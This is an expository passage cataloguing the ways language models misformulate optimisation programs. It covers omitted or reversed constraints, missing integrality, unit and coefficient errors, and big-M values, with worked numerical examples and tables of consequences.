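The opposite mistake, writing an inequality as an equality, is often noticeable because it can make the program infeasible. Chen and colleagues record a case from training in which a language model required the final stock at every location to equal demand. If two depots hold 8 and 2 units and each needs 4, for example, these equalities require a total of 8, but moving goods between the depots cannot change the total of 10. In the recorded case, the language model received an infeasible status, then changed the equalities to "at least" constraints and kept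 the objective of minimising transport cost. In the two-depot example, that correction gives a plan that moves 2 units to the second depot and leaves the 2 spare units at the first.

In the workshop, the outcome of this mistake depends on which constraint it affects. If the formulation requires the workshop to use exactly 25 hours, the program is infeasible because every plan uses an even number of hours. If it requires exactly 21 units of wood, the solver reports a profit of 210, from either five tables and three chairs or seven tables alone, and nothing indicates that a better plan exists.

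### Misread quantifiers and wrong sums

Quantifiers are expressions such as "exactly two", "at most two", "every" and "some". If the workshop's contract had asked for exactly two tables, the right plan would be two tables and five chairs, with a profit of 200. A language model that reads the contract as "at most two" gets the same plan, because the two tables are worth making at present prices. If a chair earned more than 60, the same misreading would give six chairs and no tables. A language model that reads "at least two" gets the wrong plan even at present prices, with four tables and four chairs.

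A language model that misreads "every" can write a constraint that omits most of a requirement. For example, if a clinic needs a nurse on each of three shifts, a constraint requiring at least one nurse across all three lets the solver staff one shift and leave two empty. Li and colleagues describe a similar error with machine repairs that must continue without a break. A constraint on the total number of repair days lets the solver scatter those days across the calendar.

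Sums can go wrong in the same way. In the delivery example, replacing the two separate requirements with a single total of 10 units gives a plan that sends everything to the near customer and nothing to the far one, at a reported cost of 10 instead of 20. A check of the totals still passes because total deliveries equal total demand.

A sum can also cover the wrong items. If the workshop's labour constraint counts only the hours spent on chairs, it becomes 4y ≤ 25. The solver then returns a plan of three tables and six chairs, which has a profit of 270 but needs 30 hours. If the constraint counts the chair hours twice, it becomes 2x + 8y ≤ 25, and the solver returns seven tables and a profit of 210. The invented rule about twice as many tables as chairs gave the same plan and profit, so a reader cannot tell from the output which of the two errors occurred.

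A resource limit becomes too loose if the constraint omits some of the resource use, and too strict if it counts some use twice. The effects are reversed for a minimum requirement. Sums over people or places can also include ones that should be excluded. For example, if only qualified employees may do a job but the constraint requires one person from the whole staff to do it, the solver can assign someone unqualified, and will do so if that person is cheaper.

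### The constraint errors compared

The table gives the results at the original prices unless it says otherwise. Pairs in brackets are numbers of tables and chairs.

| Error | Relation to the true model | Signal | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour omitted | Relaxation | None from the solver; adding up the hours exposes it | (2, 7), reported profit 280, needs 32 of 25 hours |
| Contract omitted | Relaxation | None | Right plan now; breaks the contract if a chair earns more than 60 |
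| Wood and labour omitted | Relaxation | Unbounded | No usable plan |
| Balance omitted (canals) | Relaxation | Absurd plan, if someone traces the water | Reports a flow of 10 when 4 is possible |
| Starting stock omitted (paint shop) | Relaxation | None from the solver; comparison with the real stock exposes it | Reports a cost of 26 instead of 45; paint runs out |
| Implicit rule omitted (motors) | Relaxation | Absurd plan | Three machines and no motors |
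| Invented rule, x ≥ 2y | Restriction | None | (7, 0), workable but earns 10 less |
| Contract reversed, x ≤ 2 | Neither | None | (2, 5), workable but earns 20 less |
| Labour reversed | Neither; no plan in common | None from the solver; adding up the hours exposes it | (2, 7), reported profit 280, needs 32 of 25 hours |
| "Exactly 5" weakened to "at least 5" (deliveries) | Relaxation | None | Harmless while extra units cost money and no other rule calls for them |
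| "Exactly 5" weakened to "at most 5" (deliveries) | Relaxation | Absurd plan | Delivers nothing |
| Wood limit written as an equality | Restriction | None | (5, 3) or (7, 0), workable but earns 10 less |
| Labour limit written as an equality | Restriction | Infeasible | No plan |
| "Exactly two" read as "at most two" | Relaxation | None | Right plan now; breaks the contract if a chair earns more than 60 |
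| Separate demands replaced by a total | Relaxation | None in the totals; individual deliveries expose it | The far customer receives nothing |
| Labour summed over chairs only | Relaxation | None from the solver; adding up the hours exposes it | (3, 6), reported profit 270, needs 30 of 25 hours |
| Chair hours counted twice | Restriction | None | (7, 0), workable but earns 10 less |

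## Errors in the variables and the objective

A formulation can include every constraint in the text and still be wrong if its variables take the wrong values or represent the wrong things, or if its objective ranks the plans wrongly. Studies disagree on where language models make the most errors. *ORThought* reports the most in constraints, followed by variables and objectives, whereas Li and colleagues labelled more errors in variables than in constraints, and very few in objectives. The workshop's correct answer is still four tables and four chairs, with a profit of 220.

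### Missing integrality

*Automated Optimization Modeling via a Localizable Error-Driven Perspective* (2026) reports that language models often have difficulty choosing between integer and continuous variables. Lian and colleagues found that the models tend to use continuous variables for decisions that only make sense in whole units. Their prompt therefore has the model check whether a fractional value of each variable makes physical sense, such as whether someone can order 2.7 pallets.

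If the workshop program allows fractions of tables and chairs but keeps z as a yes/no variable, the solver returns 4.25 tables and 4.125 chairs, with a profit of 232.5. The status is optimal, the plan stays within the wood and labour limits, and the profit is less than 6% too high. Only the fractions reveal the error, and they go unnoticed if the code rounds its output or the quantities are so large that nobody looks at the decimals.

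Rounding does not reliably fix this either. Here, rounding to the nearest whole number happens to give the right plan, but with 22 units of wood instead of 21, the fractional optimum is 4.75 tables and 3.875 chairs. Rounding to five tables and four chairs breaks both the wood and labour limits, and rounding down to four and three earns 180, although 220 is possible.

Allowing z to take fractional values as well distorts the reported profit more. The set-up constraint, y ≤ 20z, then requires z to be only 4.125/20, or about 0.21, so the program charges about a fifth of the set-up cost. The plan stays the same, but the reported profit rises to 280.125.

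The error is hardest to see when z is the only variable that has lost its integer restriction. The solver then returns the correct plan of four tables and four chairs, but wrongly reports a profit of 268. The only fraction is z = 0.2, which code that prints just the production plan would not show. If the set-up cost rose to 100, the best plan would be seven tables and no chairs, for a profit of 210. The faulty program would charge only 20 for the chair line and still recommend four of each, reporting a profit of 260 when the real profit would be 180.

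Li and colleagues give the example of a warehouse that is 0.4 open. They also describe a haulage program that uses an average cost per tonne instead of the cost of whole trucks, which has a similar effect without a fractional variable. If a truck carries 10 tonnes and costs 100, the average is 10 per tonne. An 11-tonne shipment then costs 110 in the program, but the firm has to pay 200 for two trucks.

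### Problems where fractions do no harm

Some linear programs give whole-number answers without an integrality requirement. The best-known case is the assignment problem, in which each worker does one job and each job goes to one worker. Let xᵢⱼ be the share of job j that worker i does. The shares add up to 1 for each worker and each job.

Suppose a plan gives a worker a fractional share of a job. That worker's shares add up to 1, so the worker must also have a fractional share of another job. That job must be split with another worker, and so on, until the chain closes into a loop. Alternately raising and lowering the shares around the loop by a small amount keeps every total at 1, and so does making the opposite changes. The fractional plan is therefore halfway between two other feasible plans, so it is not a corner of the feasible set.

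If a linear program over such a feasible set has an optimum, it has one at a corner, and the widely used simplex method returns a corner. Other methods can return a mixture of tied plans, but the optimal value is still right. The same argument applies to network flows when all supplies, demands and capacities are whole numbers. Specialists often leave the variables continuous on purpose in these cases. A strict comparison of feasible sets would still count the program as wrong because the program allows fractional plans, even though no linear objective can make a fractional plan better than every whole-number plan.

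One extra constraint can remove this protection. Suppose two workers must each do one whole job. The first pairing earns 10 and takes 8 hours of overtime, while the opposite pairing earns 6 and takes 2 hours. Without an overtime limit, the solver chooses the first pairing whether the variables are integer or continuous. With a limit of 5 hours, a solver using continuous variables mixes the pairings half and half and reports earnings of 8, although the only workable plan is the second pairing, which earns 6.

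### Needless integrality

Requiring whole numbers where fractions make sense is a restriction. Li and colleagues give the example of blending, where a plant can weigh out any amount of an ingredient. Suppose a mill needs 10 kilograms of feed with at least 20% protein. Grain has 10% protein and costs 1 per kilogram, and soya has 40% and costs 4. The cheapest mix contains 3⅓ kilograms of soya and costs 20. If the program allows only whole kilograms, the solver uses 4 kilograms of soya and the mix costs 22.

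The second mix looks correct, and its round numbers may even make it look more trustworthy. For a batch of 10 tonnes, rounding to whole kilograms would make almost no difference. But if the recipe for a 10-kilogram batch required exactly 20% protein, no mix of whole kilograms would meet it, and the solver would report that the program is infeasible.

### Signs and default bounds

A variable can also have the right type but the wrong range. In an example from Li and colleagues, an employee may work up to 40 hours a week, but the program sets the limit at 8, which turns a weekly limit into a daily one. The opposite mistake is to omit the upper limit, which allows any amount of overtime.

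If a program allows negative values for a variable that should be nonnegative, the solver can return an impossible plan. Suppose a customer needs 10 units, and two warehouses hold 30 each. Delivery costs 2 per unit from the first and 5 from the second, so the right plan costs 20. If shipments can be negative, the solver sends 30 units from the first warehouse and −20 from the second. The total is still 10 units, but the cost is −40 because the negative shipment subtracts 100 from the objective. Without a stock limit at the first warehouse, the program would be unbounded.

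The effect of a missing sign restriction depends on the software. In JuMP, a variable has no bounds unless the code adds them, so the negative shipment is possible. Gurobipy's default lower bound of zero prevents this error but can cause the opposite one. *DualSchool* reports variables that were accidentally fixed at zero in this way. Gurobipy also treats variables as continuous and minimises the objective unless the code specifies otherwise, so a forgotten setting can change a variable's domain or the objective's sense without any line looking wrong.

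The default lower bound of zero is wrong for quantities that can be negative, such as a bank balance or the difference between actual and planned output. Suppose a firm can either earn 50 in each of two months, or lose 20 in the first month and earn 150 in the second. If the program has a variable for each month's profit and leaves its lower bound at zero, it excludes the second plan. The solver then reports a total of 100 when 130 is possible, and its output does not show the excluded plan.

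### Missing indices

Most business programs use families of variables indexed by product, place or week. Li and colleagues describe a production plan in which output is indexed by product but not by month, so the program cannot represent when production takes place.

The direction of the error depends on how the program uses the single variable. The paint shop's cheapest plan makes 5 litres in the first week and 10 in the second, at a cost of 45. If one variable stands for production in both weeks, the shop has to make the same amount each week. The solver then returns a plan of 7.5 litres a week, which costs 47.5 including storage. This error is a restriction, and the plan works but costs more than necessary.

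If the variable instead stands for total production and the program also combines the two weekly balances, the result is a relaxation. Suppose the shop can make at most 8 litres a week. It must make 7 litres in the first week and store 2 of them, so the true minimum cost is 47. The combined program requires only that 15 litres fit within a total capacity of 16, so it gives a minimum cost of 45 and does not give a weekly schedule.

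An extra index can be just as harmful. Suppose a shop must order goods before it knows whether customers will want 5 units or 15, which are equally likely. It buys each unit at 6 and sells it at 10, and unsold units are worthless. The best order is 5 units, with a profit of 20. If the order variable has an index for the level of demand, the program can order 5 units in one case and 15 in the other, for an average profit of 40. The shop cannot follow this plan because it would need to know the demand in advance. Decisions the shop makes after learning the demand do need such an index.

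Indices can also cover the wrong set. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a crew schedule has variables for captains but none for first officers. This relaxes the problem, so a flight can appear fully staffed with half its crew missing. In another, the code restricts the problem by discarding zero-cost routes because they look like data errors, although they may be the best ones.

### Variables that stand for the wrong object

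A routing program needs variables that represent which roads each van takes. Li and colleagues describe programs whose variables represent the quantity of goods on each road instead. A flow of goods can split at a junction but a van cannot, so the solution may satisfy every customer's demand and still contain no route that a driver could follow.

A variable can also describe the right object in the wrong direction. Lian and colleagues tested language models on problems in which a shop may use premium stock to serve customers who wanted the basic product, but not the reverse. In pilot tests, four leading models reversed the direction about 35% of the time. A program with this error can send basic goods to premium customers even though its stock and sales totals still balance.

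The inventory variables caused similar errors. Each has an index for the number of weeks before the goods expire, so the index should fall by one every week. Language models often reversed the order, which makes new stock expire immediately or never, depending on the rest of the program.

### Reversed objective sense

If the workshop program minimises profit, the solver returns a plan that makes two tables and no chairs but still sets up the chair line. The profit is 0, because the two tables required by the contract earn 60 and the unused line costs 60. Minimising something that should be large tends to produce a plan that does as little as the constraints allow.

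Maximising a cost that should be minimised often makes the program unbounded. If a depot must deliver at least 5 units to each customer and has no upper limit, the deliveries and their cost can grow indefinitely. Capacity limits prevent this, but the solver then uses as much expensive capacity as it can, and the waste may be obvious.

A reversed objective sense is hardest to notice when the constraints fix how much the business does and the objective determines only how it does it. Suppose depots A and B each hold 10 units, and two shops each need 10. Delivery costs per unit are as follows.

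| | Shop 1 | Shop 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Depot A | 4 | 6 |
| Depot B | 5 | 4 |

The cheapest plan sends depot A's stock to shop 1 and depot B's to shop 2, at a cost of 80. If the program maximises the cost instead, it swaps the destinations and the cost rises to 110. Each depot still ships its 10 units and each shop still receives its order, so someone has to compare the plan with another or know the costs to notice the error. In a similar example from Li and colleagues, a power company meets all its demand but buys from the most expensive generators first.

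### Missing, repeated and reversed terms

An error in one term of the objective can leave the plan unchanged. If the workshop program adds the set-up cost instead of subtracting it, the solver returns four tables and four chairs and reports a profit of 340. If the program omits the cost, the plan is the same and the reported profit is 280. Each error raises the reported profit of every plan with the chair line by a fixed amount, so it can affect whether to set up the line but not how many tables and chairs to make once the line is running. At a set-up cost of 100, the workshop should not set up the line, but both programs return a plan that does.

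A cost can also appear in the objective without having any effect. Suppose a language model introduces two yes/no variables for the chair line, one to charge the line's cost and the other to allow chair production, but never links them. The solver sets the second to one and leaves the first at zero, so the result is the same as if the cost were missing.

Other omissions change the plan immediately. Li and colleagues describe a staffing program that leaves out the cost of dismissals, so firing people and hiring them back looks cheap. Suppose a firm starts with ten workers and needs ten, six and ten over three months. Each worker costs 3 a month, each hire 1 and each dismissal 4. The best plan keeps all ten throughout, at a cost of 90. Without the dismissal cost, the solver chooses a plan that dismisses four workers and rehires them, at a reported cost of 82, but the firm would pay 98 because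 of the four dismissals.

Lian and colleagues extend their test for missing constraints to the objective by changing a cost instead of a capacity. The extended test would catch the omitted set-up cost, but it can also flag a correct program if the changed cost, such as a late-delivery penalty, does not affect the current optimum.

Double counting makes an activity look more expensive or more profitable than it is. Suppose the workshop's profits of 30 per table and 40 per chair already allow for wages, but the program subtracts wages of 5 an hour again. A table and a chair then each appear to earn 20, even though the chair takes twice as long. The solver returns seven tables and no chairs, with a reported profit of 140. The plan actually earns 210, which is 10 less than the best plan.

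A sum over the wrong index can have the same effect. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, a program charges for the total stock in a warehouse but repeats the charge for every product, so with three products the storage cost triples. Lian and colleagues report that language models often charge a storage cost on goods that expire unsold, as well as the cost of wasting them. For the basic product in their test problems, this raises the cost of an expired unit from 2 to 3. This is an error under the rules of their benchmark, but a real shop might pay to store goods overnight before throwing them away.

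A reversed sign on a penalty turns it into a reward. Suppose a warehouse program subtracts the cost of shortages from total cost instead of adding it. If the shortage must equal the unmet demand, the cheapest plan delivers nothing. If the shortage only has to be at least the unmet demand, which is enough when the sign is right, the shortage can increase without limit and the program is unbounded.

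### A related but different measure

Sometimes the objective is a sensible measure of performance, but not the one the business asked for. Li and colleagues use the example of refrigerated deliveries, where the firm wants the longest route to be as short as possible so that no load stays on the road too long. A language model may instead write an objective that minimises the total length. Suppose two vans can either drive 45 kilometres each, or 70 and 10. The program would select the second plan because its total is 80 kilometres rather than 90, even though its longest route is 70 kilometres rather than 45.

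To minimise the length of the longest route, a linear program usually adds a variable L, requires L to be at least the length of each route, and minimises L. If the program omits those requirements, L doesn't depend on the routes, so the solver sets it to zero and returns any feasible set of routes. The value of zero is the only sign of the error.

A language model can also substitute a different objective when the intended one is a ratio, because a linear objective cannot contain a ratio directly. Suppose a data centre wants the most revenue per unit of energy. One plan earns 100 with 50 units of energy, or 2 per unit, and another earns 60 with 20 units, or 3 per unit. A program that maximises revenue alone chooses the first plan, although the second is better by the intended measure.

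A program can misrepresent a problem with several goals even when its objective includes all of them. In an example from Li and colleagues, an airport wants to reduce its longest delay first and consider total delay only to break ties. Suppose one plan has a longest delay of 40 minutes and a total delay of 200 minutes, while another has a longest delay of 50 minutes and a total of 100. The airport would prefer the first plan. Adding the two measures gives 240 for the first plan and 150 for the second, so a program that minimises their sum selects the second.

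### Hard rules and preferences

Every plan must obey a hard rule, while a preference can be broken if the downside of following it is too large. A linear program normally expresses a hard rule as a constraint and a preference as a penalty in the objective. Li and colleagues consider confusing the two especially dangerous when it affects safety, as when a chemical plant's program allows a tank to fall below its minimum level to lower costs.

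A penalty that replaces a constraint may work at today's prices but be too low after a price change. Suppose the workshop program replaces the contract with a penalty for each table short of two. At today's prices, any penalty gives the right plan, because the best plan makes four tables anyway. If the profit on a chair rises to 70, making no tables earns 10 more than honouring the contract, before the penalty for the two missing tables. The penalty must then exceed 5 per table to ensure that the best plan meets the contract.

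Even a large penalty can hide a conflict. If the contract required eight tables, the workshop would not have enough wood, and a program with the contract as a constraint would be infeasible. With a penalty of 100 per missing table instead, the solver returns seven tables and an optimal status. Modellers sometimes use penalties deliberately to find out which promises a business cannot keep, but the output then has to show the shortfall.

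The opposite mistake is to turn a preference into a constraint. In an example from Li and colleagues, a factory wants to balance work across its production lines as far as possible, but the program requires equal loads. With two lines and nine whole batches, that program is infeasible. With ten batches, it assigns five to each line whatever the cost. If a batch costs 10 on one line and 30 on the other, the equal split costs 200. A manager who would pay only 5 to reduce the difference between the lines by one batch would rather put all ten on the cheaper line, which costs 100 plus a penalty of 50 for the imbalance.

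A written problem doesn't always make clear whether a rule is a requirement or a preference. "Workloads should be balanced" could be either, and if it is a preference, the program needs a penalty rate for imbalance that the text may not give. A language model has to choose a reading and perhaps invent a number, and the solver's output looks equally tidy either way.

### The variable and objective errors compared

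These results use the original prices unless the table says otherwise. Pairs in brackets are again numbers of tables and chairs.

| Error | Relation to the true model | Signal | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions of tables and chairs allowed | Relaxation | Fractional plan, if the output shows it | (4.25, 4.125), reported profit 232.5 |
| Fractions allowed for z as well | Relaxation | Fractional plan, if the output shows it | (4.25, 4.125), reported profit 280.125 |
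| Fractions allowed for z only | Relaxation | None unless the code prints z | Right plan now, reported profit 268; wrong plan at a set-up cost of 100 |
| Fractions allowed in a pure assignment problem | Relaxation | None | Harmless |
| Whole kilograms required (feed) | Restriction | None | Costs 22 instead of 20 |
| Negative shipments allowed | Relaxation | Absurd plan; unbounded without a stock limit | Reports a cost of −40 instead of 20 |
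| Monthly profit kept at zero or above by default | Restriction | None | Earns 100 instead of 130 |
| One production variable for both weeks (paint shop) | Restriction | None | Costs 47.5 instead of 45 |
| Separate order for each level of demand | Relaxation | Absurd plan, if someone notices the two orders | Reports a profit of 40 when 20 is possible |
| Workshop profit minimised | Same plans, reversed objective | Absurd plan | Two tables and an unused chair line, value 0 |
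| Delivery cost maximised (two depots) | Same plans, reversed objective | None | Costs 110 instead of 80 |
| Set-up cost omitted | Same plans, wrong objective | None | Right plan now, reported profit 280; wrong plan at a set-up cost of 100 |
| Set-up cost added | Same plans, wrong objective | None | Right plan now, reported profit 340; wrong plan at a set-up cost of 100 |
| Wages subtracted twice | Same plans, wrong objective | None | (7, 0), workable but earns 10 less |
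| Total route length instead of longest route | Same plans, wrong objective | None | Longest route is 70 kilometres instead of 45 |
| Contract turned into a penalty | Relaxation, with a changed objective | None | Right plan now; breaks the contract if a chair earns 70 and the penalty is below 5 |
| Balanced workloads made compulsory | Restriction, with a changed objective | Infeasible for nine batches; none for ten | Ten batches cost 200, when the manager would prefer a plan that costs 100 |

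## Errors in coefficients, units and big-M values

A formulation can have the right variables, constraints and objective but contain a wrong number. Such errors are easy to miss because nearly everything else is correct. *Automated Optimization Modeling via a Localizable Error-Driven Perspective* examined 100 wrong formulations by Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. On average, about a third of the variables, constraints and objectives in each formulation were faulty, according to a language model acting as judge.

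Some wrong coefficients are arithmetic mistakes. *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* describes a problem with two pet foods. One sells for 2.80 and costs 2.15 to make, and the other sells for 2.00 and costs 1.55, so the profits are 0.65 and 0.45. The language model set up the right calculation but simplified it to 1.15 and 0.65. This overstates both profits and raises the ratio of the first to the second from 1.4 to 1.8. If the products compete for the same ingredients, that ratio can determine which one the factory makes.

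In the workshop examples below, the correct answer is again four tables and four chairs, with a profit of 220.

### Mismatched units

The workshop has 25 hours of labour, or 1,500 minutes. If a language model writes the limit in minutes but leaves the coefficients in hours, the constraint becomes 2x + 4y ≤ 1,500. Wood runs out long before production reaches that limit, so the solver returns two tables and seven chairs, with a profit of 280, just as it would if the labour constraint were missing. Checking that every rule has a constraint would not catch the error, because there is one for labour. The test by Lian and colleagues, which cuts a capacity almost to zero and looks for a change in the optimum, would probably miss it too, because a limit that close to zero restricts production even when the units don't match.

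The reverse error puts the coefficients in minutes and the limit in hours, which gives 120x + 240y ≤ 25. The two tables in the contract make the left side at least 240, so the program is infeasible. Without the contract, the solver would return a plan that makes nothing, which is also easy to notice. But if only the chair coefficient is in minutes, the constraint becomes 2x + 240y ≤ 25, which rules out chairs but still allows seven tables. The solver then reports a profit of 210 without any warning.

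Converting both sides of a constraint or every term of the objective to another unit is harmless, but converting only some terms of the objective can change the solution. If the set-up cost is in cents and the profits are not, the chair line's set-up cost enters the program as 6,000 and the solver returns seven tables and no chairs. Li and colleagues give an example from a data centre, where a program multiplies the electricity price per kilowatt-hour by the power in kilowatts but omits the length of the time slot.

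Suppose a job needs 10 kilowatts for half an hour. Electricity costs 0.40 per kilowatt-hour now and 0.20 later, but delaying the job adds a charge of 1.50. Running the job now costs 2, and running it later costs 2.50. If the program omits the half-hour factor, it doubles the energy costs, so it compares 4 with 3.50 and delays the job.

Even consistent units can cause errors if they make the numbers very large or very small, because solvers work with limited precision. Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* demonstrates this by randomly rescaling the 2,172 variables of a linear program, which is like changing their units and leaves the program mathematically equivalent. With factors of up to 1,000, the solver found the same optimum but needed more steps. With factors of up to 10 million, it warned that its solution violated the constraints, and with factors of up to 100 million, it reported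 that the program was infeasible or unbounded. Gurobi recommends that the coefficients span no more than six orders of magnitude.

### Percentages

A percentage can be wrong by a factor of 100. Suppose a mill needs 10 kilograms of feed with at least 20% protein, made from grain with 10% protein and soya with 40%. The cheapest correct mix costs 20. If the program writes the protein contents as 10 and 40 but the requirement as 0.2, any mix satisfies the requirement. The solver then uses only grain, at a cost of 10, and the feed has half the protein it needs. If the program writes the contents as 0.1 and 0.4 but the requirement as 20, it is infeasible.

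A language model can also apply a percentage to the wrong total. Suppose chairs may make up at most 50% of the workshop's output. The correct constraint is y ≤ 0.5(x + y), which simplifies to y ≤ x and allows the plan with four of each. If the model takes 50% of the tables instead, it writes y ≤ 0.5x. The solver then returns seven tables and no chairs, and the workshop earns 10 less than it could.

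### Swapped coefficients

A language model can copy every number correctly but attach some of them to the wrong product or resource. The workshop's results depend on which pair of numbers the model swaps.

| Numbers swapped | Plan (tables, chairs) | Reported profit | What happens in the workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per table and per chair | (2, 7) | 280 | Needs 32 of 25 hours |
| Wood per table and per chair | (10, 0) | 300 | Needs 30 of 21 units of wood |
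| Profit per table and per chair | (7, 0) | 280 | Workable, but earns 210 |
| Wood limit and labour limit | (8, 0) | 240 | Needs 24 of 21 units of wood |

None of these swaps produces a warning from the solver.

Li and colleagues also describe transport programs that read a cost table with its rows and columns swapped. The code runs normally if there are as many depots as shops. Suppose three depots each hold 10 units and three shops each need 10. Delivery costs 1 per unit from depot A to shop 2, from B to 3 and from C to 1, and 5 per unit on every other route. The best plan uses the three cheap routes and costs 30. With the table transposed, the solver sends A's stock to shop 3, B's to shop 1 and C's to shop 2. It reports a cost of 30, but these deliveries actually cost 150.

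Answer matching cannot catch a transposed cost table when there are as many depots as shops and they all handle the same quantity. Swapping the depots and shops in any plan gives a plan that costs the same under the transposed table, so the two optimal values are equal whatever the costs.

### Weekly and total quantities

A number can be wrong in a program because it applies to a different length of time. With a limit of 8 litres a week, the paint shop's cheapest plan costs 47, as shown earlier. If the program uses the two-week total of 16 litres as the limit for each week, the solver returns 5 litres and then 10, at a reported cost of 45, but the shop cannot make 10 litres in a week. If the program uses 8 litres as the limit for both weeks together, the program has no feasible solution, because the shop needs 15.

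The same mistake can happen with fixed costs. Suppose setting up the chair line costs 200 and the setup lasts four weeks, while the workshop's other numbers are weekly. The setup then costs 50 a week, and the best plan is still four tables and four chairs, for a weekly profit of 230. If the program includes the full 200 every week, its solution is seven tables and no chairs, which earns 210.

### Time indices off by one

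An index that is one period off attaches the right number to the wrong week. Suppose making a litre of paint costs 3 in the first week, 6 in the second and 3 in the third. The paint shop should make all 15 litres in the first week and store 10, at a total cost of 55. If the code uses the following week's price by mistake, it reads the first two prices as 6 and 3 instead of 3 and 6. The solver then makes 5 litres in the first week and 10 in the second, and reports a cost of 60. The shop can carry out this plan, but it pays 75.

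Starting conditions can shift in the same way. Li and colleagues describe programs that apply the opening stock to the end of the first period. At the original price of 3 a litre, the paint shop's program would then require 5 litres in store after the first week but would not fix the starting stock. The solver would set the starting stock to 12 litres, which fills the store, and production to 3 litres in the first week and 5 in the second, at a reported cost of 29 instead of 45. The shop actually starts with 5 litres, so it would run out during the first week.

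Coefficient errors are also a risk in schedules that repeat every day or week, because a shift can continue past the end of the list of periods. *An LLM-powered MILP modelling engine for workforce scheduling guided by expert knowledge* (2025) gives the example of a police department that needs 12, 8, 6 and 15 officers in the four six-hour periods of a day. A 12-hour shift costs $144 and an 18-hour shift costs $252. In the correct program, each shift has a coefficient of 1 in every period it covers and 0 in the others.

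GPT-4o defined the right eight shifts but left out five of the 20 coefficients that should have been 1. It counted each 18-hour shift in only two of its three periods, and the 12-hour shift that starts at 6 p.m. in only one of its two. Each omission makes a staffing requirement harder to meet, so the program is a restriction of the correct one. Its optimum is $3,744 a day, compared with $3,132 for the correct program. The department would have enough officers on duty at all times but would overspend by almost 20%.

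### Why small coefficient errors are hard to see

In a linear program, a small coefficient error usually produces a small change in the optimal value. A constraint's shadow price is the rate at which the optimal value improves as its limit increases. If a coefficient in a resource limit is too high by a small amount δ, a plan with xⱼ units of the affected product appears to use δxⱼ more of the resource. For a constraint with shadow price π, the reported profit therefore changes by approximately

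−π xⱼ δ.

If the workshop could make fractions of tables and chairs with the line set up, its maximum profit would be 232.5, with 4.125 chairs and a shadow price of 7.5 per hour of labour. Writing 4.1 hours per chair instead of 4 lowers the reported profit by about 7.5 × 4.125 × 0.1 = 3.1, or about 1.3%. Few managers know their best possible profit precisely enough to notice. If the constraint has slack, its shadow price is zero and a small enough error doesn't change the reported profit.

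When the variables must be whole numbers, the result stays the same over a range of coefficients and then jumps. Any value above 3.8 and up to 4.25 hours per chair gives the correct plan and profit of 220. At 3.8, the solver switches to three tables and five chairs, which would take 26 hours. At 4.3, the original plan no longer fits within the available hours, and the reported profit drops to 210.

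The size of the error is also a poor guide to its effect. If the program gives the profit on a chair as 55 instead of 40, the solver still returns the right plan, but if it gives 37, the solver returns seven tables and no chairs. The reported profit of 210 is accurate for that plan because the wrong coefficient is multiplied by zero. A manager who recalculates the plan's profit with the true figures will also get 210, although a better plan exists.

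### How a big-M constraint works

The workshop's set-up link, y ≤ Mz, allows chairs only when z = 1, and M must be at least the largest possible number of chairs. The labour limit and the contract give 4y ≤ 25 − 2x ≤ 21, so y is at most 5.25, or 5 in whole chairs. The smallest valid M is therefore 5.

More generally, a modeller who wants aᵀx ≤ b to apply only when z = 1 writes

aᵀx ≤ b + M(1 − z),

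and M must be at least the largest amount by which any otherwise feasible plan exceeds b.

A big-M constraint enforces only the implication it states. If the chair line also required a minimum run of five chairs, the program would also need y ≥ 5z. The best plan would then be seven tables and no chairs, but without the extra constraint the solver would still return four tables and four chairs. Li and colleagues describe a similar omission for warehouses that must handle a minimum volume once they open.

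### M too small

If M = 2, the workshop can make at most two chairs even with the line running. That is too few to repay the set-up cost, so the solver returns seven tables and no chairs, with a profit of 210. Nothing in the output suggests an error, and the manager may conclude that chairs are not worth making.

An invalid M does not always change the answer. With M = 4, the solver returns the right plan because the best plan makes four chairs. But if the profit on a chair rises to 70, the best plan makes five, and the constraint excludes it.

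A valid M can also become too small when the data change. Suppose a language model correctly derives M = 5 and writes it into the code as a fixed number. If overtime then raises the labour limit to 33 hours, the best plan is two tables and seven chairs, for a profit of 280. The old M limits the workshop to five chairs, so the solver reports a maximum profit of 230. Code that recalculates M from the labour limit avoids this.

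In scheduling, a small M can impose an unintended order on jobs. Suppose job j must start after job i finishes, but only if a yes/no variable places j second. Li and colleagues consider such a constraint in a schedule about 100 time units long, with M = 10. If j runs first and i finishes at time 30, the constraint should be off, but it still prevents j from starting before time 20.

### Link omitted or reversed

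Without the set-up link, the solver can choose chairs and leave z at zero. It then returns four tables and four chairs with a reported profit of 280, the same result as when the objective omits the set-up cost.

If the language model reverses the link and writes y ≤ 20(1 − z), the constraint allows chairs only when the workshop does not set up the line. The solver again returns four of each and reports 280. Fixing z at 1 and solving again distinguishes this error from an omitted link. If the link is omitted, the solver still returns four of each and reports 220. If the link is reversed, it returns seven tables and no chairs and reports 150.

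Li and colleagues describe a reversed overtime constraint that lets staff exceed regular hours only when the overtime mode is off. If the mode has a cost, the solver leaves it off and the extra hours are free.

### M too large

An overlarge M is logically correct, so checking the mathematics of the formulation will not reveal a fault. It causes trouble because solvers allow for rounding in computer arithmetic by accepting values very close to whole numbers. Gurobi's documentation gives a default integrality tolerance of 0.00001, so the solver may treat a yes/no variable with that value as zero.

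With M = 1,000,000, the workshop's link becomes y ≤ 1,000,000z. Making four chairs then requires z to be only 0.000004, which is within the tolerance. The program charges 60 × 0.000004, or 0.00024, for the chair line and reports a profit of 279.99976. If the code rounds its output, the result looks the same as that of a program without the link.

At most M times the tolerance can be produced without a set-up, which is 10 chairs when M = 1,000,000 and 0.0002 of a chair when M = 20. A large M does not always cause this error. Gurobi notes that its solver does not deliberately search for solutions that exploit the tolerances. Its presolve step, which simplifies a program before the main search, may also prevent the error by finding tighter bounds. In the workshop, presolve could use the labour constraint to derive a small upper bound on the number of chairs. It is less able to find such a bound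 when the limit comes from knowledge that is not in the program.

A stricter tolerance is only a partial remedy. AIMMS's *GUROBI MIP Integrality* gives 0.000000001 as the smallest setting and warns that too small a value can make the solver wrongly report a program as infeasible. Gurobi says a stricter tolerance often slows the solver a lot for limited benefit, and recommends a separate setting that makes the solver work harder to avoid such solutions.

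A large M can also slow the solver down. A solver typically starts on an integer program by solving a relaxation that allows fractions, and the relaxation's optimum is an upper bound on the profit. The solver then splits the problem into branches and discards those whose bounds are no better than a plan it has already found. A large M can loosen these bounds, which leaves more branches to search.

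| M | Best whole-number plan | Profit | Bound when fractions are allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (7, 0) | 210 | 210 |
| 4 | (4, 4) | 220 | 230 |
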